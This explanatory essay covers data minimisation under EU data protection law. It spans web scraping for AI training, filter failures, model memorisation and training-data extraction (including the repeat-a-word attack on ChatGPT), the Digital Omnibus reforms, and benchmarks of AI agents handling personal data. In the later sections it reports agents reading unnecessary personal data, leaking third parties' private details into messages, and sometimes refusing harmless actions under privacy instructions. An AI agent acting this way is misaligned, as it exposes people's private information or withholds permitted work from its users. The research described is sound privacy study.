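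The necessity test also gives odd results at this scale. Suppose a developer trains on 10 billion pages, 100 million of which (1%) contain personal data. Suppose also that the part of the model's error that more data can remove is proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the number of pages. Leaving out the pages with personal data would multiply that part of the error by 0.99^−0.1, an increase of only 0.1%. If 30% of the pages contained personal data, leaving them out would increase it by 3.6%. Judged by volume alone, the personal data therefore do little to reduce the model's error, and any single page does even less.

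But this calculation assumes the missing pages are a random sample of the web, and pages about people aren't. A model trained on no text about real people couldn't answer a question about a prime minister, and it would contain little information about how patients describe pain. The developer can reasonably claim to need some personal data but can't say which.

The developer of a general-purpose model must still state a purpose. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a set of recommendations by the French data protection regulator, rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad. The CNIL expects the developer to state the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and its technical capabilities. As good practice, the developer can add the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions it has ruled out, and the conditions of use.

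That gives an inspector something to check, but it excludes very little data. "A large language model that can write, translate and summarise" would probably be specific enough, and nearly every page of text on the web is relevant to it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. The guidelines deal with the people who appear on web pages used to train generative AI. They cover private companies that scrape these pages, or copy them automatically, for training, as well as companies that train on pages someone else has scraped.

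The EDPB considers consent unrealistic because a developer can't find and ask everyone whose data it will collect. Putting something online doesn't amount to consent, even on a site that doesn't try to keep scrapers out.

Informing people is difficult too. The GDPR normally requires a company that gets people's personal data from elsewhere to tell them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer scrapes social media and forum pages going back 20 years, without direct identifiers. It can publish a notice on its website and take other protective measures instead of contacting thousands or millions of people. In another, a developer scrapes the discussions of 5,000 people with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them. In effect, a developer can more easily avoid telling people individually if it collects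 more data about more people.

### Four steps of scraping

The EDPB distinguishes *targeted* scraping, which might collect only pages in a certain language or addresses ending in europa.eu, from *untargeted* scraping, in which software follows every link it finds. A short list of starting addresses can grow to cover a large part of the internet, and the developer may know little about the personal data it now holds.

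Either kind has four steps:

1. *Defining the criteria.* The developer decides what to collect. The EDPB asks it to consider synthetic data first, set precise criteria and make an inventory of the data. It should filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions or locations, and exclude sites where such data are built in, such as social networks used mainly by minors. It should also exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping. A site can do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs may visit, or with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop programs.
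2. *Extraction.* Software copies the pages into storage. During this step, the developer should use filters that recognise personal data by their format, such as phone and social security numbers.
3. *Cleaning.* Software removes duplicates, leftover web code and unnecessary data.
4. *Structuring and storing.* The developer drops low-quality pages and puts the rest into a usable format.

Once it has the data, the developer should replace real data with synthetic data where feasible. It should also anonymise personal data or, failing that, pseudonymise them, for instance by replacing names with placeholders.

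The first step matters most for minimisation because the later steps apply to data the developer already has. The EDPB therefore wants developers to assess what data are necessary before they start scraping. It does not prohibit large training sets, but it interprets the minimisation principle as ruling out unnecessary, irrelevant or inadequate personal data in datasets of any size.

The necessity test applies again when the developer chooses a legal ground, which for private companies is usually legitimate interests. To rely on this ground, a company must have a real and lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. The EDPB accepted in Opinion 28/2024, its earlier opinion on AI models, that building a conversational assistant can be such an interest. For a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided, the new guidelines recommend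 describing the objective, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific.

The EDPB says that narrowing the collection criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial to meeting the necessity requirement. It doesn't say how narrow the criteria must be. A developer that scrapes only French-language pages has narrowed its criteria considerably but may still collect data on most adults in France.

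The developer can also improve its position by reducing the impact on people. The EDPB's suggestions include leaving out pages behind a login, limiting collection to certain periods, removing duplicates to reduce memorisation, and keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. It also suggests leaving out information that a social network sends to a scraper but doesn't show to ordinary visitors, such as access statistics, because users can't be expected to know that it is accessible.

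These measures are supposed to go beyond what the law requires, but excluding certain data and sites is listed both as a minimisation duty and as an extra measure. A developer therefore can't easily tell whether excluding health forums is an obligation or counts in its favour.

Two of the EDPB's examples show the extremes of when a developer can rely on legitimate interests. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, can't. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible pages whose content the people concerned have manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The condition that people made the content public themselves is hard to meet, because much of what the web contains about a person was written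 by somebody else, and a scraper can't reliably detect this.

### The French recommendations

The two regulators agree on most points, but the wording differs in ways that could affect a developer.

| | EDPB | CNIL |
|---|---|---|
| Very large training sets | Allowed, if the personal data in them are necessary | Allowed, on the same condition |
| What a less intrusive method must achieve | The purpose, equally effectively | The desired result, or one of the same order |
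| Sites that oppose scraping | Exclude those that use technical barriers | Exclude those too; excluding sites whose terms forbid scraping is a possible extra safeguard |
| Irrelevant data collected by accident | Delete or anonymise as soon as possible | Delete immediately |
| Objecting in advance | A possible safeguard | A possible safeguard, with a reasonable delay before training |

The second row matters most because it determines whether a small gain in accuracy can justify collecting more data, as with the weather app. If leaving out social media data lowered a model's score from 90% to 89%, a strict reading of the EDPB's test would still permit collecting that data, while the CNIL's wording favours leaving it out.

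The CNIL also says developers shouldn't use deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) by default if a method that needs less personal data would do. It recommends that they check their choices by running a small pilot study, which can use synthetic or anonymised data, and by consulting an ethics committee. This advice is useful to a hospital that wants to predict one outcome, but less useful to the developer of a large language model, because no known simpler technique does the same job and some abilities may not appear in a small pilot.

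Many developers download a public dataset instead of scraping. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the scraper and the developer are then in principle each responsible for their own processing. The CNIL lists four checks for the developer. The dataset's description should name its source, and the dataset should not obviously come from a crime or be the subject of a public sanction. Its documentation should leave no glaring doubt that it is lawful. The dataset should also contain no sensitive data or data about offences; if it does, the developer must make further checks. The developer can do the first three checks mostly by reading, but the fourth requires knowing what is in the dataset, and no one has looked through all the items in a dataset of billions.

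### What filters miss

Software can recognise some personal data by their format. A US social security number is usually written as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, so a program can find it without interpreting the rest of the page. The program will miss a number written with dots unless its search pattern allows for them, and it will wrongly flag a part number that has the same format.

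At web scale, even a small error rate affects many pages. Suppose 100 million of the developer's 10 billion pages contain a phone number, and a filter catches 99% of them, missing a million. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9.9 billion pages, it raises 99 million false alarms, as many as its correct flags. A looser pattern would find more phone numbers but would also damage more harmless text, including the code and tables that developers particularly want.

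Text can identify someone without containing a name, number or address for a filter to match. An example is the sentence "The headteacher of the island's only school resigned in March after her second miscarriage." Everyone on the island knows who she is, and anyone else could find out from the school's website. Because the sentence identifies her only when combined with facts found elsewhere, a filter that looks at its form can't catch it, and replacing names with placeholders would leave it unchanged.

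A language model could recognise that a sentence is about a real, easily identifiable person, but running one over 10 billion pages costs far more than matching patterns, and whether the person can be identified depends on what else is public. The same abilities also let models infer more about people from what is written. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess at attributes such as location, income and sex was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", which suggests Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

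CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, scraped from the web for training image models. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited about 0.1% of it. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, and more than 800 job application documents, such as CVs, that they could match to real people.

CommonPool's curators used software to find and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues confirmed over 800 faces that it had missed in their sample. The software may well have worked most of the time, but they estimated that it had missed about 102 million faces in the whole collection, or one for every 125 images. The curators hadn't filtered the captions for patterns such as email addresses, although this would have been easier than finding faces.

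### When the model repeats what it read

A trained model can reproduce personal data that the filters missed. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as contact details.

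Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated, so an obscure person should be safer than a famous one. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this in books. The largest models tested had not memorised most books, but one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised a few very popular ones almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. The headteacher's story is more like an obscure book, unless hundreds of news sites copy it.

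Personal data can be extracted from a model even if it is rare in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-2, an older model, could reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses that appeared in only one training document, so removing duplicate documents would not have prevented this.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of getting personal data out of the model, through an attack or ordinary use, is insignificant. The EDPB's scraping guidelines add that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current methods. They can filter the outputs so that users don't see a phone number, for example, but the number stays in the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads the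 model can run it without the filter.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

A sentence in a local newspaper about a headteacher's miscarriage contains health data, which the GDPR prohibits companies from processing unless an exception applies. A developer who excludes every health forum can still collect that sentence, so a literal reading of the prohibition would make almost any large scrape unlawful.

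The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines, which also process sensitive data they never asked for. The Court held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means after someone asks for the removal of a result. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can help a developer if its activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, the sensitive data are incidental, and it is difficult or impossible to tell beforehand whether the data are there.

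The developer must then do several things:

- Before collection, it sets criteria, filters and site exclusions to keep sensitive data out.
- After collection, it deletes any it finds, including when someone makes a plausible request.
- During development, it tests whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and filters the outputs.
- After release, it keeps monitoring the outputs and corrects the filters when something gets through.

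The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption, and each developer has to show that the comparison with search engines fits. The comparison fits badly for removal requests. A search engine can remove a link within minutes, and the linked page's owner can take the page down. Unless a model's developer retrains the model, it can only delete the data from its dataset and filter the model's outputs. The EDPB suggests that "unlearning", a set of methods for removing specific data from a trained model, may eventually solve this problem.

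### The Cologne court and Meta

A German court applied the necessity test to AI training before most of this guidance existed. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sought an urgent injunction. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

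The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI. It found that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive means, because training needs large amounts of data and nobody can reliably anonymise all of it. In weighing the interests, it considered that Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find, and would leave out direct identifiers such as users' email and postal addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private. For sensitive data about people who appear in others' posts, the court relied on the same search-engine judgment that the EDPB later used.

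Under this reading, the necessity test does little to limit how much data a developer can use, because a model trained on fewer posts is seldom exactly as good. The court didn't have to decide how good Meta's model needed to be, or whether half the posts would have been enough. Under the CNIL's wording, it would have had to consider both.

The Hamburg data protection authority had started its own urgent procedure against Meta and dropped it a few days after the ruling. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a second application for an injunction, from the Dutch foundation SOMI, because it saw no urgency. Courts make only a provisional assessment in such proceedings, so neither court's decision settles whether the training was lawful.

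The Cologne case was also easier than a case about scraping the open web would be, because Meta's users have accounts. Meta could notify them in its apps and give them a form for objecting. A developer that scrapes a stranger's blog can do neither. Even Meta's notices don't reach a person who has no account but whose illness a friend has described in a public post.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

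In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. As quoted in SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, the article would let controllers rely on legitimate interests, "where appropriate", as the legal ground for processing personal data they need to develop and operate AI. This would not apply where another law explicitly requires consent, or where people's rights outweigh the controller's interests. In a statement on the package, EAIF (2026) noted that the article's conditions included safeguards, data minimisation and a right to object. In the Commission's version that right was unconditional.

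ztfr.eu concluded that the article would clarify the law without transforming it, since regulators already accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground. According to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed with the Commission in February 2026 that legitimate interests could be a ground, but considered the article unnecessary. They said lawmakers should clarify its conditions if they kept it.

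The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then changed course twice. Its draft of 15 April left the article out. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the omission as final, but it lasted about five weeks. Tar and Newman's (2026) *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* reported that a draft of 21 May again suggested that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. At first, the Council put this statement only in an explanatory recital, but in September a leaked draft by Ireland, which was chairing the Council, moved it back into the GDPR's articles as Article 88bis.

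Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and approved the text on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole.

The European Parliament has no position yet. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described its camps as still far apart in early October. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that, so Article 88bis is not law and may change.

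*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the Council's agreement that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. They must still weigh those interests against people's rights, as that ground requires. Safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever legal ground a company uses.

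A narrower exception covers sensitive data that remain in training data by accident. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This resembles the EDPB's approach but wouldn't rely on comparing a developer to a search engine. A May draft excluded data collected through prompts, the instructions users type into a model, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

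Data minimisation would still apply under a new legal ground, because Article 5 applies whatever ground a controller uses. But a law that names "developing AI" as a legitimate interest encourages companies to describe their purpose just as broadly, and almost any web page then counts as necessary.

### Who wants the change

Industry mainly argues for legal certainty. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), written while the Council's text still dealt with the matter in a recital, business groups argued that a recital wasn't enough and that national regulators would interpret it differently. They said that European developers, especially small ones, face long and expensive legal assessments that discourage them from building AI products in the EU. They also wanted to revisit the exception for laws that require consent. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel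 to the Referee* (2026) likewise favoured the Commission's article and its exception for incidental sensitive data. Irish ministers quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* expect the whole package to lower costs and make European businesses more competitive.

Campaigners see the Council's text as a transfer of other people's data to AI companies. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded, calls it a "digital expropriation". It says companies could use decades-old chats and social media posts, including those of people who were never their customers, because the law would presume that the companies' interests prevail. It adds that the largest American firms would gain most, since few European ones have as much data or money. In September, ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) urged member states,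 on behalf of Europe's teaching unions, to reject the leaked draft.

noyb overstates its case when it describes the permission as automatic, at least if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. Its criticism of the safeguards is stronger. By its account, the Council's article refers to the GDPR's existing right to object and to controllers' general duty to take compliance measures, and both would apply without the reference. The existing right lets people object only for reasons related to their particular situation, whereas the Commission had proposed one without conditions.

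Even an unconditional right to object would depend on timing, because objecting after training is, as ztfr.eu points out, largely theoretical when there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model. The opt-out lists and waiting periods that the EDPB and the CNIL suggest would help more, but only for people who know that a developer is about to scrape their data.

The industry groups probably expect too much certainty. If an article stated that developers *may* rely on legitimate interests, a small company would still need much the same assessment of whether its own dataset is necessary and passes the balancing test. White reports that even Lokke Moerel, who argued in 2016 that the law would have to abandon purpose limitation, thinks the Commission's AI proposals "miss the mark" and create more problems than they solve.

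A less prominent part of the Council's text could weaken minimisation more. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the data protection authorities opposed this. The Council kept the definition but added Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people they describe, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can.

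A forum might replace its users' names with codes and sell ten years of posts to a developer. The data minimisation rule covers only personal data, so it wouldn't apply if the developer couldn't identify the users. But posts are full of stories like the headteacher's, and a developer that has also scraped the rest of the web may already hold the facts needed to identify the people who wrote them.

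## What AI assistants and agents get to see

Developers collect training data before anyone uses their model. Once people start using it, they supply personal data themselves, often in far more detail than a scraper could find. An AI assistant can receive such data in four ways:

- *Prompts* contain whatever the user types or uploads.
- *Memory* consists of notes that the assistant's software keeps from earlier conversations.
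- *Retrieval* searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.
- *Connected accounts* let the assistant open the user's mail, calendar and files.

An *agent* is an assistant that can also act for the user, for instance by sending messages or filling in forms. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to book a dermatologist appointment about a rash on her hands, and gives it access to her full inbox. The agent needs her name, her phone number, the times she is free, and perhaps the reference number of her doctor's referral. The inbox also holds ten years of bank statements, letters from her divorce lawyer, and an email in which her sister mentions having melanoma, a skin cancer.

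The hospital's disease model receives a fixed list of attributes, which someone can check before the model runs. The agent instead chooses which emails to open as it works, so there is no list to check beforehand. Unless the model runs on the nurse's own device, the text of every email the agent opens goes to the company that runs the model. Some of that text may then end up in a message to the clinic. Minimisation therefore has to limit both what the agent reads and what it sends.

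### The least revealing prompt

People can reveal too much even without connecting an inbox. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the dermatologist, and her prompt includes her name, her job, her employer and her city. The chatbot can write a good letter without her name, which she can add afterwards. Her job is relevant, because frequent hand-washing can cause a rash, but "works in healthcare" would probably be enough.

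Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, define the least revealing prompt as the solution to

maximise privacy(edited prompt) subject to quality(answer) ≥ γ

where γ is the lowest acceptable quality. An edit can keep a sensitive detail, *abstract* it ("a city in England" for "Leeds") or *redact* it, which means replacing it with a placeholder such as NAME1. For open-ended requests, software puts the real details back into the answer before a judge assesses its quality.

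Four details with three options each give 3⁴ = 81 possible prompts, and ten details give 59,049. Zhou and colleagues therefore search in order of privacy:

1. Redact and then abstract each detail separately, leaving the others alone. If both edits spoil the answer, always keep that detail.
2. Start with the prompt that hides as much as possible.
3. Give it to the model. If the answer is good enough, stop.
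4. Otherwise, create new versions that each reveal one detail a little more, such as by changing a redaction to an abstraction. Try the most private version that is still untested, and repeat.

A small language model picks the more private of two versions. Its choices matched those of human annotators on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the annotators agreed with one another.

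Zhou and colleagues applied the search to nine models and four datasets. They took 315 messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, which contain real conversations with chatbots, and 218 multiple-choice questions about medicine and law from MedQA and CaseHOLD. For the conversations, another model judged whether the answer was as good as the answer to the original message. The model being tested had to answer each multiple-choice question correctly five times in a row.

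These are the results on the conversations for six of the nine models:

| Model | Details redacted | Abstracted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Larger models generally needed fewer details, though EXAONE needed more than a Qwen model with less than a quarter as many parameters. GPT-4.1 could answer the multiple-choice questions with 98% of the details removed, but the smallest Qwen model could do so with only 32% removed. These figures are weak evidence about difficult cases, because the test included only questions that all nine models could reliably answer in full.

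The results complicate the necessity test, since the data a task needs depend on the model that does it. A company with a weak model could truthfully say it needs more personal data than a competitor with a stronger one. However, a very small model can run on the nurse's phone and use all her details without sending them to anyone. GPT-5 needs far fewer details, but any she includes go to OpenAI.

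Redaction also protected people better than abstraction. Two other language models recovered 3% to 8% of the redacted details and 6% to 15% of the abstracted ones from the remaining text, depending on the dataset.

The search is unsuitable for everyday use because it needs the model's answer to the original prompt for comparison, so the provider has already seen that prompt in full. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether models could choose the edits directly. Most of the resulting prompts revealed more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5. The models tended to abstract details they could have redacted, even when told that redaction was more protective. Some of their prompts were more private than the search's and still produced good answers, so the search doesn't always find the minimum.

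### Memory can draw out more data

An assistant with memory saves a nurse from explaining her job every time, but it can also lead her to disclose more. If she once mentioned that her shifts change, the assistant might offer to look for an appointment "after your night shift". She might then reply that she now works nights only on Thursdays, and the assistant would store that too.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured this effect with 300 simulated users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from a US census survey. A language model played each user in 80 conversations with an assistant. The software kept notes on the conversations in both versions of the experiment, but the assistant could consult notes from earlier conversations in only one. After every fifth conversation, a model tried to infer the user's attributes from the notes.

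Memory made the answers more helpful and much more consistent with earlier conversations. Early on, it sometimes reduced what a model could infer about users, because they had less to explain. By the later conversations, the notes revealed more about users whose assistant had memory, and the gap generally kept growing. About 38% of the responses from the assistant with memory mentioned something it knew only from an earlier conversation, and users often confirmed it. With memory, 18.5% of users' messages after the opening one stated an attribute outright, compared with 12.1% without it.

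Users couldn't easily stop this leakage. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and declining to discuss a subject made the model more likely to infer a sensitive value, such as having no health insurance. Strictly filtering what users said reduced the leakage but lost most of the gain in quality. Instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes worked better. It reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the gain in quality.

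The extra leakage was smallest when the software retrieved only the notes relevant to the current request. For the nurse's appointment, it might retrieve her usual working hours but not a conversation about her divorce. The evidence comes mainly from simulations, but memory also led to more inferences in a pilot with eight people.

### Reading more than the task needs

An agent that searches an inbox can see far more than its user would type into a prompt. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agents read only what they needed in 1,182 invented cases. Every case could be completed without reading unnecessary data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request those two fields or the patient's whole record.

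The agents read unnecessary personal data in 7% to 52% of the cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally read more of it, but agents with similar completion rates could differ widely. The agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of the tasks, but the GPT-5.1 agent read unnecessary data in 21% of all cases and the Claude Sonnet 4 agent in 52%.

Agents can't easily avoid reading some private information when it is in the same message as information they need. The referral number may be in an email that also describes the nurse's depression. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave agents access to working mail, chat and calendar services, and found that 79% of the facts the agents were supposed to protect appeared in something they read. Some search tools returned the full text of messages, so searching for one message also exposed the contents of others.

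### Telling others more than they need

Most tests measure what an agent sends or publishes. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents disclosed only what a task required, using 246 tasks on copies of a forum, an online shop and a site for software projects. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. It approved the code but mentioned the absence in its public comment.

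Agents built on six models of the time leaked unnecessary information in 10% to 46% of the tasks. Most leaks occurred in longer texts. At least one agent leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks of writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 tasks of adding a product to a wish list. Detailed privacy instructions with worked examples reduced the range to 6% to 18%. They also reduced the share of completed tasks by about 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless actions.

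Newer and more capable agents still leak. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. An agent consists of a model and a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. Some of the results were:

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
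|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't measure how often the agents leak in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and worded the instructions to tempt agents into including too much, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. The comparison between agents is more informative. All of them completed nearly all the tasks, so task completion is almost no indication of whether an agent protects privacy. The same Claude model's leak rate also differed by 11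 percentage points depending on the framework.

Agents protected obviously sensitive data better than ordinary personal details. On average, they leaked 17% of the credit card numbers they were supposed to protect, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. The nurse's agent might therefore withhold her bank details but still tell the clinic that she is free on Tuesday because her court hearing was postponed.

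Checking only what an agent writes can miss information it leaks through its actions. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a test on live shopping sites in which agents revealed unnecessary information five times as often through clicks and navigation as through text. If the nurse's agent visits a clinic's page about melanoma because of her sister's email, the clinic's website could record an interest that the nurse never expressed.

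### Necessary or appropriate?

A necessity test checks whether the agent could complete the task without a piece of information. Under *contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, passing on the information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that the theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which people may share it.

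The same fact can therefore be private in one flow and acceptable in another. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) describe an agent that has to send a colleague a list of office supplies. It copies the list from the user's shopping app, including the personal items on it. Sharing information about those items with the user's family might be fine.

The two tests often give the same result. The divorce letters are unnecessary for booking the appointment, and sending them to a clinic would be inappropriate. But a disclosure can also pass either test and fail the other.

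Information can be appropriate to share even when it isn't necessary. The clinic can book the nurse's appointment without knowing that she is allergic to a common skin cream, so a strict necessity test would exclude the allergy. Patients routinely tell dermatologists such things, and few would consider it a breach of privacy.

Disclosing information can be necessary for a task but still inappropriate. Suppose a clinic offers urgent appointments only to people with a family history of melanoma, and a nurse asks her AI agent to book one. The agent can't do so without mentioning her sister's melanoma. If her sister told her about it in confidence, the agent would break that confidence by telling the clinic. A necessity test alone would permit the disclosure, because the booking requires it.

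A weakness of contextual integrity is that it relies on norms, which people may disagree about and which may not exist yet for new uses of data. Norms can also protect bad habits. For example, SNCF Connect followed custom in requiring customers to give a title, but the requirement failed the CJEU's necessity test.

Wang and Zhang compared the two tests on 389 tasks. In their system, a second model lists the information in everything the agent reads. Before the agent sends anything, the second model checks each item against a rule and lets it through, makes it vaguer or blocks it. These are the average results for five agents:

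| Protection | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| General instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% |
| Check for facts that identify other people | 26.5% |
| Check for necessity | 19.7% |
| Check for contextual integrity | 17.8% |

The agents' work was about equally helpful under the last two rules. Contextual integrity did slightly better at preventing leaks, but the tasks came from a dataset designed around that theory, which may have favoured it. Enforcement mattered much more than the choice between the two. When Wang and Zhang merely put the three specific rules in the agents' instructions, they still leaked information in about 41% of the tasks on average.

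A company can apply both tests. *The Claws in Plain Sight* requires a disclosure to be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the task. This would keep the sister's diagnosis private, but would sometimes leave out harmless information such as the allergy.

### Permissions for a single task

Checking messages before they leave doesn't limit what the agent reads. Least privilege can do that in its original sense, because reading mail and changing a calendar are separate actions that a service can allow or refuse. The nurse's agent could work within these limits:

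| Limit | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Task | Book one dermatology appointment |
| Tools | Read the calendar, search the mail and fill in the clinic's form, but not delete or send mail |
| Search | Look only at messages from her doctor's surgery |
| Data returned | Receive the referral number, not the whole letter |
| Period | Keep access until the clinic confirms the appointment, and for one day at most |

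The time limit on an agent's access needs its own mechanism, because a service may check for permission every time the agent opens an email yet never withdraw that permission. If the permission has no expiry date, an agent that needed the inbox once in March can still read it in December. *CreepScope* (2026) treats checking permission at each access and withdrawing it as different properties.

Existing permissions are usually broader. Services such as Gmail use *OAuth*, a standard that lets an application into an account without the user's password. It divides access into named permissions called *scopes*, and the ordinary scope for reading Gmail messages covers the whole mailbox. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out the smallest set of scopes for each request, asks the user to approve any that are missing, and blocks all other actions. It added only a few per cent to the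 time an agent takes. But it can't divide a scope, so once the nurse allows the agent to read mail, the agent can also read the divorce letters.

An alternative is to filter the data before the agent receives them. *GapLeak* (2026) describes an earlier system, AirGapAgent, in which one language model selects the information a task requires and a second does the task with only that information. The first model still needs access to all the data, so it matters who runs it.

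Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the agent could find the nurse's free times either in her calendar, with permission to read and change it, or in her mail, with permission only to read. Reading the whole inbox exposes more information, while changing the calendar could do more damage. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of tasks constructed from Microsoft's tables had several minimal sets, none contained in another, compared with 3% for Google's. Someone has to decide which risk matters more, and for personal data the answer will often be to let the agent change more so that it reads less.

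### The price of narrow permissions

The main difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what a task requires until the agent has started. The clinic's form may ask for a referral number, then the name of an insurer, then a list of medicines. The referral may have come from a hospital instead of the nurse's own doctor, and then a search of the surgery's messages won't find it. Zhu and colleagues note that permission rules written in advance rarely cover everything and often stop agents from doing useful work.

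Asking for one attribute at a time works well for a lender with a fixed formula, but an agent using a clinic's website has no such formula.

One solution is to start with narrow access and have the agent ask the user whenever it needs more. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, and their system had to ask for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Asking before every action would be worse, and they warn that it leads to decision fatigue. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a company whose users approved 93% of permission requests from its coding agent. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, but people who nearly always click "allow" may not notice an unreasonable request.

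Approving everything when an account is first connected avoids these interruptions but gives the agent access to data that most of its tasks will never need. Zhu and colleagues found six real connections between assistants and other services that had more permissions than they needed.

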